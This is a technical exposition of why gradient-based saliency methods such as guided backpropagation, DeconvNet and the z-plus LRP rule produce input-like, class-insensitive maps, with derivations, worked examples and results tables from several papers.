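Each hidden unit in a fully connected network takes the whole image as its patch. For a colour image of $224\times224$ pixels, that is 150,528 values, so averaging would take a very large number of units. Nie and colleagues used a photograph of a tabby cat to compare a random convolutional network, with 256 filters of $7\times7$ pixels applied at every second position, with a random fully connected network of 4,096 hidden units. Of the gradient, guided and DeconvNet maps they computed for both networks, only the guided map from the convolutional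 network was a recognisable picture. For the fully connected network, the formula predicts a guided cosine of about 0.05.

They then varied the size of the hidden layer, shrinking the image to $64\times64$ pixels for the fully connected network to save computation. The guided maps improved in both networks as the hidden layer grew, but a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units still produced a worse map than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

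The single-patch formula does not predict that ranking. It gives a cosine of 0.60 for the fully connected network's 70,000 hidden units and 0.21 for 64 filters on one patch. But in the convolutional network, about twelve overlapping patches cover each pixel, and each patch has its own top weights, so some of the noise cancels. If the errors in overlapping patches were independent, the cosine would rise to about 0.59, about the same as for the fully connected network. The appearance of the remaining noise may explain the rest of the difference, since Nie and colleagues judged the pictures by eye.

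### Why DeconvNet needs max-pooling

DeconvNet has no forward mask, so filters that point away from the patch also contribute. Suppose in the eight-filter example the filters at 135° and 180° also have top weights of $+1$, and the three other inactive filters have top weights of $-1$. DeconvNet then adds the filters at 0°, 315°, 135° and 180°, which cancel in pairs, so the signal is zero.

A max-pooling layer between the ReLUs and the dense layer changes this, because its switches send the signal back only to the unit with the largest value in each window. ReLU outputs are never negative, so that unit is inactive only if every unit in its window is inactive. The switches therefore block the signal to most inactive units, as the forward mask missing from DeconvNet would, and DeconvNet's formula becomes approximately that of guided backpropagation.

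Adding more filters cannot remove all of the approximation's error. Some pooling windows contain no active unit, so the switch selects an inactive one. If each of the four units in a $2\times2$ window were active half the time, independently of the others, this would happen in 1 of 16 windows. It should happen more often in smooth parts of an image, where neighbouring patches are alike and a filter that is inactive on one is likely to be inactive on the others. Pooling also discards active units that are not the largest in their window. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches may explain the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet maps.

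Adding max-pooling to the random convolutional network changed the DeconvNet map from noise to a recognisable cat but left the gradient and guided backpropagation maps unchanged. DeconvNet also reproduced the photograph in fine detail in a random VGG-16, which has several pooling layers.

Researchers had noticed years earlier that the switches matter in trained networks. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) reports that DeconvNet recovered many of the image's edges from a network with max-pooling, but no discernible structure from one with average pooling, which has no largest value to record. Zeiler and Fergus wrote that a reconstruction resembles a piece of the input because the switch settings are peculiar to that input. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) also calls the switch positions crucial for DeconvNet,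 and Mahendran and Vedaldi treat them as auxiliary information that the reversed network takes from the forward pass. The theory adds a reason why this information yields a copy of the image rather than some other pattern that depends on the image.

### Deeper random networks

In a deep network, the first convolutional layer receives a signal propagated back from the layers above instead of having its own top weights. Nie and colleagues argue that in a random network this signal also behaves like independent normal values with mean zero, so it can replace the top weights and the earlier derivation still applies.

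Their proof assumes that whether a unit in the next layer is active is independent of any single one of its incoming weights. One weight does have little influence on the unit's state, but this influence matters when added up over many filters, because it makes the active filters point along the patch. A similar effect in higher layers tends to make the guided signal that reaches the first layer's outputs larger where the activations are larger.

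This dependence helps the recovery. If the signal at each filter is proportional to the filter's activation, the inner sum has the mean

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,w_i^Ty_j)\,w_i\;\approx\;\frac{N\sigma^2}{2}\,y_j .$$

It now keeps the patch's length as well as its direction, so the patches no longer need to have equal lengths. In the eight-filter example, weighting the active filters by their activations gives $(2,0)$, whose cosine with the input is exactly 1. Nie and colleagues' conclusion about deep random networks can therefore hold even though one step of their argument omits part of the effect.

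### The step to trained networks

Trained filters are unevenly spread across directions. If they all lie within one range of directions, some image patches activate none of them, and no signal returns to those patches. Nie and colleagues call the directions of such patches a "dead zone". The first layer of a trained image network contains many edge detectors, so patches without edges tend to drop out there, and higher layers remove more patches. The result is a partial copy of the image that keeps the edges but loses much of the background.

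Visual comparisons fit this account. Nie and colleagues compared guided maps from a trained VGG-16 with the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. The two looked alike, but the guided maps omitted some background that the edge detector kept. Maps from ResNet-50 were similar except for grid-like textures. Nie and colleagues suspect that the network's skip connections cause these textures, but they did not test this.

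Their explanation of why the trained map ignores the class is weaker. They found that two randomly chosen units in VGG-16's first dense layer had almost the same histogram of incoming weights. From this they infer that any two units in the layer have almost the same guided map, $F(x)$. The guided map for a class is a sum of these units' maps with non-negative coefficients, so if every unit's map is $F(x)$, every class's map is also $F(x)$, up to scale.

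But units with similar weight histograms need not have similar guided maps. Shuffling a unit's incoming weights leaves its histogram unchanged but completely changes which features it responds to. Something else, such as the averaging in the layers below, would have to make the maps similar. The paper's own experiments are better evidence, because guided maps for different logits of the trained network were close together and randomising the dense layers hardly changed them.

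The evidence supports the claim that the map does not distinguish one decision of the network from another. Nie and colleagues go further and conclude that the maps are "unrelated to the network decisions". That is too strong, because the trained convolutional layers determine which parts of the image remain in the map, and every decision of the network depends on those layers.

### One rule for several methods

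The 2018 theory does not cover the z-plus rule, although z-plus maps fail the same tests. In their March 2025 preprint, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu propose a single explanation for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and z-plus. They measure a map's alignment with the input by the cosine between the two and argue that all three methods increase this alignment.

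Let $a_{l-1}$ be the activations of layer $l-1$, $W_l$ the weights of the next layer, $M_l$ its forward mask and $r_l$ the signal that arrives at it from above. The gradient passes back $W_lM_lr_l$. A filtering rule first sets some entries of $W_l$ or $M_l$ to zero, which Zheng and colleagues write as $F_l(W_lM_l)$. They call it a "negative filtering rule" if, whenever it removes anything,

$$\langle a_{l-1},\,F_l(W_lM_l)\,r_l\rangle>\langle a_{l-1},\,W_lM_l\,r_l\rangle .$$

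The terms that it removes must, taken together, have pulled the signal away from the activations.

Guided backpropagation satisfies this condition. With no biases, an active unit with pre-activation $z_j$ contributes $z_jr_j$ to the right-hand side. Since $z_j$ is positive, removing a negative $r_j$ raises the total. In the eight-filter example, with the input in place of the activations, the total rises from 1 to 1.71. The z-plus rule instead removes negative weights, which has the same effect because the activations they multiply are never negative. Zheng and colleagues leave out the z-plus rule's denominators, treating them as scaling factors. DeconvNet does not fit the definition because it has no forward mask.

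RectGrad only partly fits the definition of a negative filtering rule. With a threshold of $\tau=0$, it removes negative products of activation and signal, as guided backpropagation does. A higher threshold also removes small positive products, which can lower the inner product. If three active units have products of 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1.5, the inner product falls from 6 to 5. Zheng and colleagues call RectGrad a negative filtering rule without restricting the threshold, and they set the threshold at the 90th percentile in their experiments.

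### The two theorems

The first theorem concerns a random network with one hidden layer and many filters. If the weights have mean zero and the filters have no preferred direction, a negative filtering rule gives a map approximately proportional to the input. The proof uses the geometric idea that removing vectors that point away from the input turns the sum of the remaining ones towards it.

Zheng and colleagues present their assumption as milder than that of Nie and colleagues, who required independent normal weights. It is milder only if the weights within a filter may depend on one another, because independent weights with no preferred direction must be normal.

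The definition of the rule is also too weak to imply the result by itself. A rule that removes a single negative signal out of a thousand satisfies the inequality, but its map is almost identical to the gradient and just as noisy. The theorem requires a rule that removes negative signals in general, as guided backpropagation does.

Even the z-plus rule does not fully recover the input in such a network. If the input is $(1,0)$ and the filters are spread evenly over all directions, every active filter has a positive first weight, and half of them have a negative second weight. The rule sets those negative weights to zero, so the second pixel's average signal is half that of the first. With more filters, the signal approaches a multiple of $(2,1)$, whose cosine similarity with the input is 0.89. Multiplying by the input at the end would remove the second pixel's score, but only because that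 pixel is zero in the input.

Some of the visible differences between the methods come from their final steps. RectGrad and LRP multiply by the input, whereas guided backpropagation has no such step. When Zheng and colleagues left these steps out, the methods' maps looked much more alike, and with random weights they all resembled the image.

The second theorem extends the argument to deep networks by splitting the backward pass at any chosen layer. Between the output and that layer, the signal becomes aligned with the layer's activations, and the aligned signal then propagates to the input. This step accounts for the dependence between activations and signal that was missing from the earlier proof. Zheng and colleagues also find that replacing the signal at the chosen layer with the layer's activations improves alignment. The calculation above with activation-weighted filters gives the same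 result.

### Changing and removing weights

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory's conditions by drawing weights from Gaussian, ring-shaped and uniform distributions, and by removing weights. They report that their theory predicted the experimental results more accurately than earlier theories did. The geometry indicates how much each condition should matter.

Filters on a ring have the same length and no preferred direction, so the theorem covers them. The eight filters above are a coarse version of such a ring. Weights drawn uniformly from a square do have preferred directions, because the corners lie farther from the centre than the sides, but the effect on the map is small. For an input at 22.5° to one of the axes, the mean of the active filters lies at 16.3°, and its cosine similarity with the input is 0.99. The map can therefore approximately recover the input even when the filters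 have some preferred directions.

A mean of zero matters much more. If all weights and pixel values are positive, every filter is active on every patch. The average filter then points in the same direction whatever the patch contains, so the map no longer reproduces the image.

The effect of removing filters depends on which ones are removed. Random removal leaves fewer filters to average over but favours no direction. Removing only the 315° filter from the eight tilts the average of the active filters, and the cosine falls from 1 to 0.92 even when all top weights are positive. Removing every filter that a patch activates creates a dead zone.

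These conditions explain why maps from random networks resemble the image, but trained filters do not satisfy them. Zheng and colleagues also use the theory to explain the cascade results, arguing that random weights do not disrupt the alignment. For the map to stay similar after randomisation, the trained weights must also produce good alignment, and the first theorem does not establish that they do.

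### Information used or scores of importance

Zheng and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the resemblance than Nie and colleagues did. They argue that a guided map shows the input information the network used for its decision, and that it is a mistake to read the map's values as importance scores. In their view, this explains why the maps look sensible and hardly change when the weights are randomised, yet still do well on occlusion tests, which cover the highest-scoring regions and measure how far the output falls.

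Good evidence supports the second half of this claim, that the values are not scores. Where a guided map approximates the input, a negative value means that the pixel is darker than average, not that it counts against the class. Zheng and colleagues found some evidence for this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They kept only the pixels in each image that had above-average values in the guided map, and measured how much the network's decision changed. The size of the change was only weakly related to whether the network had classified the original image correctly. The relationship was stronger when they selected pixels by absolute value, which keeps strongly negative ones.

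To test whether the maps contain the information that the network used, they fed the maps back into it. They rescaled each guided map to the range of the original image and gave it to a ResNet-18 with 92.47% accuracy. Let $A_L$ be the features that enter the last layer and $v_k$ the weights for class $k$, and let a star mark the values when the map is the input. Their measure is

$$S=1-\frac{\lVert v_k^*A_L^*-v_kA_L\rVert_1}{\lVert v_kA_L\rVert_1}.$$

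The measure equals 1 if the contributions to the class do not change, and falls below 0 if they change by more than their original size. Its values formed two peaks, one above zero and one below. The network classified images in the upper peak correctly more often, and this relationship was clearer than in either of the tests that kept selected pixels.

A filtered copy of the image could produce the same result. Guided maps preserve edges, and a network may recognise many objects from their edges whether or not the map picks out what it used. Images that the network classifies by a wide margin may also be more likely to keep their classification under almost any distortion, which would link $S$ to accuracy. Feeding the network the output of an ordinary edge detector, or the map that starts from a layer's activations instead of a class, would test the filtered-copy explanation. If these inputs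 gave equally high values of $S$, high values would be weak evidence about the guided map in particular.

The backdoor experiments come closer to having a known answer. An attacker plants a backdoor by training a network to give a chosen output whenever an image contains a certain trigger. Zheng and colleagues used four kinds of attack, each with a success rate above 99%, and found that the guided maps highlighted the triggers. $S$ fell in the upper peak for BadNet and Dynamic, and in the lower peak for InputAware, whose triggers work only on particular images, and WaNet, which warps the image. They conclude that some triggers determine the output alone, while others need the surrounding image.

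A trigger may also show up in the guided map because it is conspicuous, even if the network does not use it. Computing the guided map of the same image on a network without the backdoor would test this. If that map highlights the trigger just as strongly, the trigger's presence in the attacked network's map does not show that the attacked network used it.

Guided maps can also omit information that the network used. In the three-unit network of the opening section, the second input counts heavily against class A, yet its guided score is zero. Replacing a layer's backward signal with its activations improves alignment, even though it makes the map independent of the class being explained. Good alignment therefore shows that parts of the image passed through the network's filters, but not that the network used them to choose the class.

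## Why the z-plus rule loses the influence of the upper layers

For a given image, the z-plus rule's backward pass is a product of non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues argued in 2020 that the columns of this product tend towards the same direction, so that the choice of class can change only the scale or sign of the map.

### The backward pass as one matrix

Let $Z_l$ be the z-plus matrix that passes relevance from layer $l$ to the layer below. Column $j$ holds the shares that unit $j$ gives to its inputs, which add up to 1. If $r$ is the starting relevance at the logits of an $n$-layer network, the map is

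$$Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,r = C\,r .$$

Pixels can be negative, so deep Taylor decomposition uses other rules for the first layer, but those rules also give only non-negative scores.

Each column of $C$ is the map for one class with a starting relevance of 1. Two classes get the same heat map exactly when their columns point in the same direction. A matrix has rank 1 when all its non-zero columns lie along one line, so that it can be written as $C=u\gamma^T$ with two vectors $u$ and $\gamma$. Then

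$$C\,r=(\gamma^T r)\,u ,$$

and every starting vector gives a multiple of $u$. Since the columns of $C$ sum to 1, a rank-1 $C$ has identical columns, and a class with logit $S_c$ gets the map $S_c\,u$. A negative logit reverses the sign of the map. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that the usual scaling of maps for display removes even this last degree of freedom.

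The same property explains the failure in the cascade. Suppose the product of the lowest $k$ matrices, $Z_1\cdots Z_k$, has rank 1. Randomising the layers above $k$ does not change the activations or weights that make up these matrices, so the map remains a multiple of the same vector.

We can also picture the z-plus rule as a random walk. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) treat relevance as a quantity spread over paths through the network, and note that it factorises like the joint probability of a Markov chain. With the z-plus rule, the shares are actual probabilities. The walk starts at a class's logit and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share. The map gives the probability that the walk ends at each pixel. After enough steps, where a random walk ends often no longer depends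 on where it started, so the map may no longer depend on the class.

In the three-unit network from the opening section, the z-plus rule loses the distinction between the classes at the first step. For both class A and class B, only the first hidden unit contributes positively, so both columns of the last layer's matrix are $(1,0,0)$.

### The shrinking cone

Every column of $Z_1Z_2$ is a sum of columns of $Z_1$ with non-negative coefficients, so it lies inside the cone spanned by the columns of $Z_1$. Likewise, the columns of $Z_1Z_2Z_3$ lie inside the cone spanned by those of $Z_1Z_2$, and so on. The cone never widens, and under suitable conditions it narrows to a single direction. The argument requires non-negative matrices because a negative coefficient could take a column outside the cone.

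A two-by-two matrix shows how quickly the cone can narrow. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $A$ are 36.9° apart. The columns of $A^2$ are $(1.25,1)$ and $(1,1.25)$, which are 12.7° apart, and those of $A^4$ are only 1.4° apart. The next table gives the cosine between the columns for $A$ and for two matrices with negative entries.

| Power | Rows $(1,0.5)$ and $(0.5,1)$ | Rows $(1,-0.5)$ and $(0.5,1)$ | Rows $(1,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,1)$ |
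|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | $-0.80$ |
| 2 | 0.976 | 0 | $-0.976$ |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0 | $-0.997$ |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0 | $-0.9997$ |

Multiplying by $A$ stretches the direction $(1,1)$ by a factor of 1.5 and shrinks the direction $(1,-1)$ to half its length. Each multiplication therefore shrinks the difference between a vector's two entries, relative to their sum, to a third of its previous value. Dividing $A$ by 1.5 makes its columns sum to 1, and the result could be the matrix of a z-plus layer. After four such layers, starting relevances of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ become about $(0.506,0.494)$ and $(0.494,0.506)$.

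The matrix with rows $(1,-0.5)$ and $(0.5,1)$ rotates every vector by 26.6° and lengthens it by about 12%. This preserves angles, so the columns of every power of the matrix are orthogonal, and two vectors that start in different directions never align.

Products of matrices with negative entries can also converge. If a matrix has rows $(1,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,1)$, the columns of its powers come to point in opposite directions, so the powers also approach rank 1. Convergence depends on whether the product stretches one direction more than the others. Thomas (2013), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Products of 2 × 2 Nonnegative Matrices*, makes this precise for matrices drawn at random from a finite set of non-negative matrices, at least one of which is not diagonal. The directions of the product's columns converge exponentially fast if and only if the product has two different long-run growth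 rates.

### The theorem and its conditions

Sixt and colleagues' theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1,A_2,A_3,\dots$ that approaches a limit. The matrices may have different shapes, but their size must stay bounded and none may have a column of zeros. If the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns, the theorem states that

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}A_i=u\gamma^T .$$

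Strictly speaking, only the directions need to converge. The entries of the powers of $A$, for example, grow without bound.

The proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns of the matrix product. Sixt and colleagues show that the cosine of this angle never decreases as more matrices are multiplied together, and since a cosine cannot exceed 1, it must converge. They then argue that its limit must be 1 unless the limit matrix has one of the excluded forms, because a cosine with a smaller limit would have to keep growing by at least a fixed factor, which is impossible.

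The conditions as stated are not quite sufficient. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&2&0\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. But the second and third columns of its $n$th power are $(2^n-1,\,2^n,\,0)$ and $(2^n-1,\,0,\,2^n)$. Their cosine rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and stops there. *Projective convergence of columns for inhomogeneous products of matrices with nonnegative entries* (2009) studies products of $d\times d$ matrices in which the columns can have as many as $d$ limiting directions, so being non-negative is not enough by itself.

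The z-plus rule escapes this problem because its columns sum to 1. Define the overlap of a matrix $Z$ as

$$m=\min_{j,k}\sum_i\min(Z_{ij},Z_{ik}),$$

the smallest amount that any two columns have in common. For two starting vectors $r$ and $r'$ with the same total relevance,

$$\lVert Zr-Zr'\rVert_1\le(1-m)\,\lVert r-r'\rVert_1 .$$

If no two columns of a non-negative matrix are orthogonal, every pair has a positive entry in some common row, so the overlap $m$ is greater than 0. Each layer then multiplies the distance between the two relevance vectors by at most $1-m$. For $A/1.5$, the overlap is $2/3$, which gives the factor of one third found above. If we divide each column of the three-by-three counterexample by its sum, the overlap is $1/3$, and the powers of the resulting matrix do approach rank 1.

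This inequality also gives a rate of convergence. The theorem alone does not determine how close the product of 16 matrices is to rank 1, because it concerns an infinite sequence, and a real network's finite layers could be continued into such a sequence in any way. Skip connections, for instance, slow the convergence. If half the relevance skips the layer $A/1.5$ unchanged, the distance shrinks only to two thirds of its previous value instead of one third.

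### Why wide layers converge faster

Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. They treated each convolution as a $1\times1$ kernel, so a $3\times3$ kernel connecting 256 channels to 128 became a $256\times128$ matrix. With non-negative entries, the cosine between columns approached 1 exponentially fast. Setting half the entries to zero slowed the convergence only a little, and after seven steps the columns agreed to within floating-point precision.

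The cosines rise faster than in the two-by-two example because a wide layer averages over many units. Suppose the matrices have 512 rows and columns, and every entry is the absolute value of a standard normal number. Two columns of one such matrix have a cosine of about 0.64. Two columns of the product of two such matrices have a cosine of about 0.9994, because each entry of the product sums 512 terms, and the positive mean they share adds up while their deviations from it largely cancel.

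Signed entries have no such shared mean. If the entries are independent normal numbers centred on zero, products of $N\times N$ matrices eventually approach rank 1, but the two largest growth rates differ by only about $1/(2N)$ per layer. With 512 rows, alignment would take roughly a thousand layers. Sixt and colleagues also multiplied the positive entries of normal matrices by $\alpha$ and the negative ones by $\beta$, and found that the products still converged for $\beta$ below 4, so a few negative values don't guarantee that information about the class is preserved.

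PatternNet also uses signed matrices, but it converges for a different reason. It replaces each unit's weight vector $w$ with a pattern proportional to $\mathrm{cov}[h]\,w$, where $\mathrm{cov}[h]$ is the covariance of the layer's inputs. Repeated multiplication by a covariance matrix turns almost any vector towards the direction in which the data vary most. PatternNet multiplies once for each unit, so the patterns in a layer already tend towards that direction. In almost all of VGG-16's layers, the pattern matrix's largest singular value was more than six times its second largest. PatternAttribution multiplies the patterns by the weights entry by entry. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it converges and relied on measurements.

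### Cosine similarity convergence

To measure how much of the starting relevance survives in a trained network, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence (CSC). It replaces the relevance vectors at random and leaves the weights alone:

1. Run an image through the network and choose an upper layer.
2. Draw two vectors of independent normal numbers, and put each in place of the relevance at that layer.
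3. Propagate both vectors towards the input with the method's own backward rule.
4. At each layer on the way, compute the cosine between the two results. In a convolutional layer, compute it separately at every position, across the channels.
5. Repeat with other vectors and images, and plot the median against the layer.

CSC isolates the backward rule because the activations and weights stay the same. It also shows at which layers the influence of the starting vector disappears, which comparing finished maps cannot reveal. Finding the rank of $C$ directly would take a lot of computation, because $C$ has about 150 million entries for an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and colour images of $224\times224$ pixels.

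A fully converged chain can give a cosine of either 1 or $-1$. Random starting vectors contain negative numbers, so their totals may have opposite signs, and a rank-1 matrix then turns them into opposite multiples of $u$. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ have a cosine of $-0.9997$ after four multiplications by $A$. Either way, the vectors lie along a line that no longer depends on where they started, so only the cosine's magnitude matters.

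The experiments used the same 200 images per network as the other tests in the paper, with five random vectors for each image. The networks were VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 classifier with four convolutional and two dense layers. Every method except DeepLIFT and LRP-z reached a cosine of at least 0.99, or an angle of at most about 8°. LRP-z keeps negative contributions and, in a plain ReLU network, equals the gradient times the input.

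| Method | How the random relevance vectors behaved |
|---|---|
| z-plus | Aligned among the fastest; median cosine above 0.999999 on the CIFAR-10 network |
| PatternNet | Aligned among the fastest |
| PatternAttribution | Aligned more slowly, but still exponentially |
| LRP with $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$ | Aligned less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| LRP-z, DeepLIFT | Did not converge |

The CIFAR-10 network has only six layers, but its cosine of 0.999999 still corresponds to an angle of less than a tenth of a degree. The rule can therefore lose the influence of the starting vector even in a network without great depth.

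Cosine similarities at the input pixels are weaker evidence because an image has only three channels, and vectors with three entries are often nearly parallel by chance. Sixt and colleagues saw the cosine similarity jump at the input for this reason, so they plotted its distribution at the first convolutional layer instead.

### Why small kernels slow the convergence

A unit in a dense layer can send relevance to every active unit below it, so the shares of any two units usually overlap. A convolutional unit sends relevance only to a small patch. Two units whose patches do not overlap have orthogonal columns, which violates the theorem's condition for that layer.

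With $1\times1$ kernels, relevance stays at the same spatial position. The vectors of channel values at each position converge to one direction, but the starting relevance still determines how much each position receives. With $3\times3$ kernels, relevance spreads by one position in each direction per layer. On the $7\times7$ feature maps near the top of ResNet-50, relevance from opposite corners can reach a shared input after three such layers, though the overlap between distant corners is small. On a $14\times14$ map, this takes seven layers. Sixt and colleagues therefore describe convergence across the whole image as slower than in dense layers, but still considerable in ResNet-50.

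This distinction limits what CSC shows in convolutional layers. Because CSC compares the vectors position by position, it would indicate complete convergence for a network of $1\times1$ convolutions, even if all the relevance for one class went to the left of the image and all the relevance for another went to the right. The random-logit test compares whole maps, and its SSIM values near 1 show that on VGG-16 the distribution over positions hardly depends on the class either. The three dense layers at the top of VGG-16 probably account for much of this, since they mix relevance from all positions before it reaches the convolutions. Some versions of LRP use a signed rule in the dense layers and keep z-plus below, which lets the class affect how relevance is distributed over a coarse grid.

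Sixt and Landgraf found the same insensitivity in a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. They computed z-plus maps on the CLEVR-XAI dataset for the correct answer and for an incorrect one, and the maps did not visibly differ.

### A justification for each layer is not enough

Montavon and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to justify the z-plus rule for one unit at a time. Their derivation does not address the effect of applying the rule through many layers in succession, which is the subject of the rank-1 argument.

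Sixt and Landgraf also found a fault in the deep Taylor derivation of the z-plus rule. A first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the reference point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. They computed the reference points for 1,000 inputs to a small random network with three layers of ten units. Under each of the four rules they tested, including z-plus, some points lay outside the input's region. This undermines the claim that deep Taylor decomposition guarantees a correct explanation, but it does not by itself explain why the maps ignore the class, which results from the product of non-negative matrices.

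Sixt and colleagues reject another explanation, which they attribute to Gu and colleagues, that missing ReLU masks and pooling switches cause the upper layers to lose their influence. The formula for the shares supports them about the masks. Each share is proportional to the activation $a_i$, so an inactive unit receives no relevance, with or without a separate mask.

### What the theorem leaves out

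The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, DeconvNet or RectGrad. These methods keep negative weights, so the cone argument fails at the first step. Their backward pass is also not linear.

The three-unit network shows that the guided backward pass is not a matrix multiplication. The guided map is $(1,0)$ for a class with output weights $(1,-3,1)$ and $(0,2)$ for a class with output weights $(-1,2,0)$. The sum of the two logits has output weights $(0,-1,1)$. If the backward pass were a matrix multiplication, the map for this sum would be the sum of the two maps, $(1,2)$. It is $(0,0)$, because the only active unit with a non-zero output weight has a negative weight.

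Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that the backward ReLU leads to a different failure, citing Nie and colleagues' analysis, in which guided maps approximately recover the image. Yet their summary also describes guided backpropagation and DeconvNet as converging to a rank-1 matrix. The measurements support only the claim that random starting vectors end up nearly parallel under these rules too. A nonlinear rule can send most starting vectors to similar maps and still respond strongly to a few that random sampling could miss. For a matrix, the results for one full set of linearly independent starting vectors determine the results for all others. Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks as the typical fault of rule-modified backpropagation, with guided backpropagation as their example, but the z-plus rule and the backward ReLU fail these checks through different mechanisms.

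The theorem also does not identify the vector $u$ that every class ends up with. This vector depends on the image and on the activations and positive weights of the lower layers, so randomising those layers can still change a z-plus map. Zheng and colleagues' proposal that $u$ aligns with the input is a separate claim, since the rank-1 argument would also hold if $u$ looked like noise.

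## Whether letting negative values through restores sensitivity

If maps are insensitive because the backward rule discards negative values, a rule that keeps them should pass the sensitivity tests. Khakzar and colleagues checked this in 2020 by changing only how three rules treat signs and repeating both tests on VGG-16.

### Three rules with and without negative values

Removing the backward ReLU from guided backpropagation leaves the plain gradient. For RectGrad, Khakzar and colleagues replaced the condition $a_iR_i>\tau$ with $|a_iR_i|>\tau$, which also lets strongly negative signals through. For layer-wise relevance propagation, they compared the z-plus rule with LRP-0, which is LRP-gamma with $\gamma=0$.

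| Rule | Negative values | Class correlation | Pointing game | Restricted game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Discarded | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Gradient | Kept | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| RectGrad | Discarded | 0.99 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Signed RectGrad | Kept | 0.72 | 59.5% | 53.8% |
| z-plus | Discarded | 0.99 | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| LRP-0 | Kept | 0.59 | 51.1% | 44.2% |

Only the rules that keep negative values produced maps for the top and bottom classes with a correlation below 0.99. These rules also lost 5.7 to 7.6 points in the restricted game, compared with at most 1.2 for the rules that discard negative values. The larger loss is a sign of sensitivity to the class.

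The weight test divided the methods in the same way. Khakzar and colleagues ran the cascade on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that RectGrad and z-plus were as insensitive as guided backpropagation, while all three signed versions responded to the randomisation.

Noise could explain some of the fall in correlation, but not the pointing-game result, since random peaks would score the same in both games. The similarity measure may even understate the improvement, because Khakzar and colleagues correlated histograms of oriented gradients, which usually stay the same when the sign is reversed.

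The three pairs are not fully independent, because all three signed versions are closely related to the gradient. With a threshold of 0, signed RectGrad passes back exactly the same values as the gradient, and LRP-0 equals the gradient times the input in a plain ReLU network. The experiment identifies the cause of the failure, but letting negative values through in guided backpropagation just brings back the speckled gradient maps that people found hard to read.

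Khakzar and colleagues also warn that the signed methods still highlight much the same things for different classes on many images, even though their maps change. The pointing game results support this warning. On the same images, Grad-CAM's score dropped by 25.2 points in the restricted game, more than three times as much as the gradient's.

### Losing the signs in a single step

Khakzar and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment with Grad-CAM, taking absolute values before summing the weighted channels and changing nothing else.

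| Method | Class correlation | Pointing game | Restricted game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values | 0.69 | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 66.2% | 54.1% |
| FullGrad | 0.48 | 58.4% | 50.5% |

Suppose one channel responds to a cat and another to a dog, and each has a weight of $+1$ for its own class and $-1$ for the other. The map for "cat" is then the cat channel minus the dog channel, and the map for "dog" is the reverse. With absolute values, both maps are the sum of the two channels and show both animals.

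Grad-CAM++ applies a ReLU to the gradients before summing them, and FullGrad, which also uses the gradients with respect to the biases, takes absolute values in every layer. Both fall between the two versions of Grad-CAM. When Khakzar and colleagues applied the absolute-value version to earlier layers, the class correlation rose to between 0.94 and 0.99, and the maps became outlines of whatever stood out in the image. They also report that randomizing the weights did not change these maps.

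Taking absolute values causes the failure here by preventing positive and negative evidence from cancelling, even though it keeps the size of every negative value.

### DeepLIFT without the mixing

DeepLIFT provides a more direct test of cancellation, because it keeps track of positive relevance $r^+$ and negative relevance $r^-$ separately. In a linear layer, the positive part is

$$r_l^{+}=M_{>0}\odot\left(W^{+T}r_{l+1}^{+}+W^{-T}r_{l+1}^{-}\right),$$

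where $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain the positive and negative weights, and $M_{>0}$ selects the units whose activation is higher than for the reference input. A similar formula gives the negative part. Negative relevance that meets a negative weight becomes positive, so the two parts influence each other at every layer.

Sixt and colleagues ablated this exchange, so that positive relevance passes only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The positive part then passes through a chain of non-negative matrices. The negative part effectively does too, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. The rank-1 argument therefore applies to both.

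As predicted, random relevance vectors aligned about as fast under the ablated version as under z-plus, unlike under the full method. Numerical instability spoiled the measurement in the first layers of ResNet-50, so the evidence comes mainly from the other networks.

The ablated rule still carries negative numbers to the input, so their presence is not enough to restore sensitivity. The rotating matrix of the previous section, with rows $(1,-0.5)$ and $(0.5,1)$, shows the effect of mixing signs. If its negative entry is set to zero, its columns no longer stay at right angles. The cosine between them is 0.45 for the altered matrix, 0.89 for its fourth power and 0.98 for its tenth.

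### Giving negative contributions more weight

The alpha-beta rules of LRP multiply positive shares by $\alpha$ and negative shares by $\beta$, with $\alpha-\beta=1$. The z-plus rule is the case $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$. Sixt and colleagues found that random vectors still aligned at the most common setting, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$. Large enough values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ prevented this, but the maps then became noisy.

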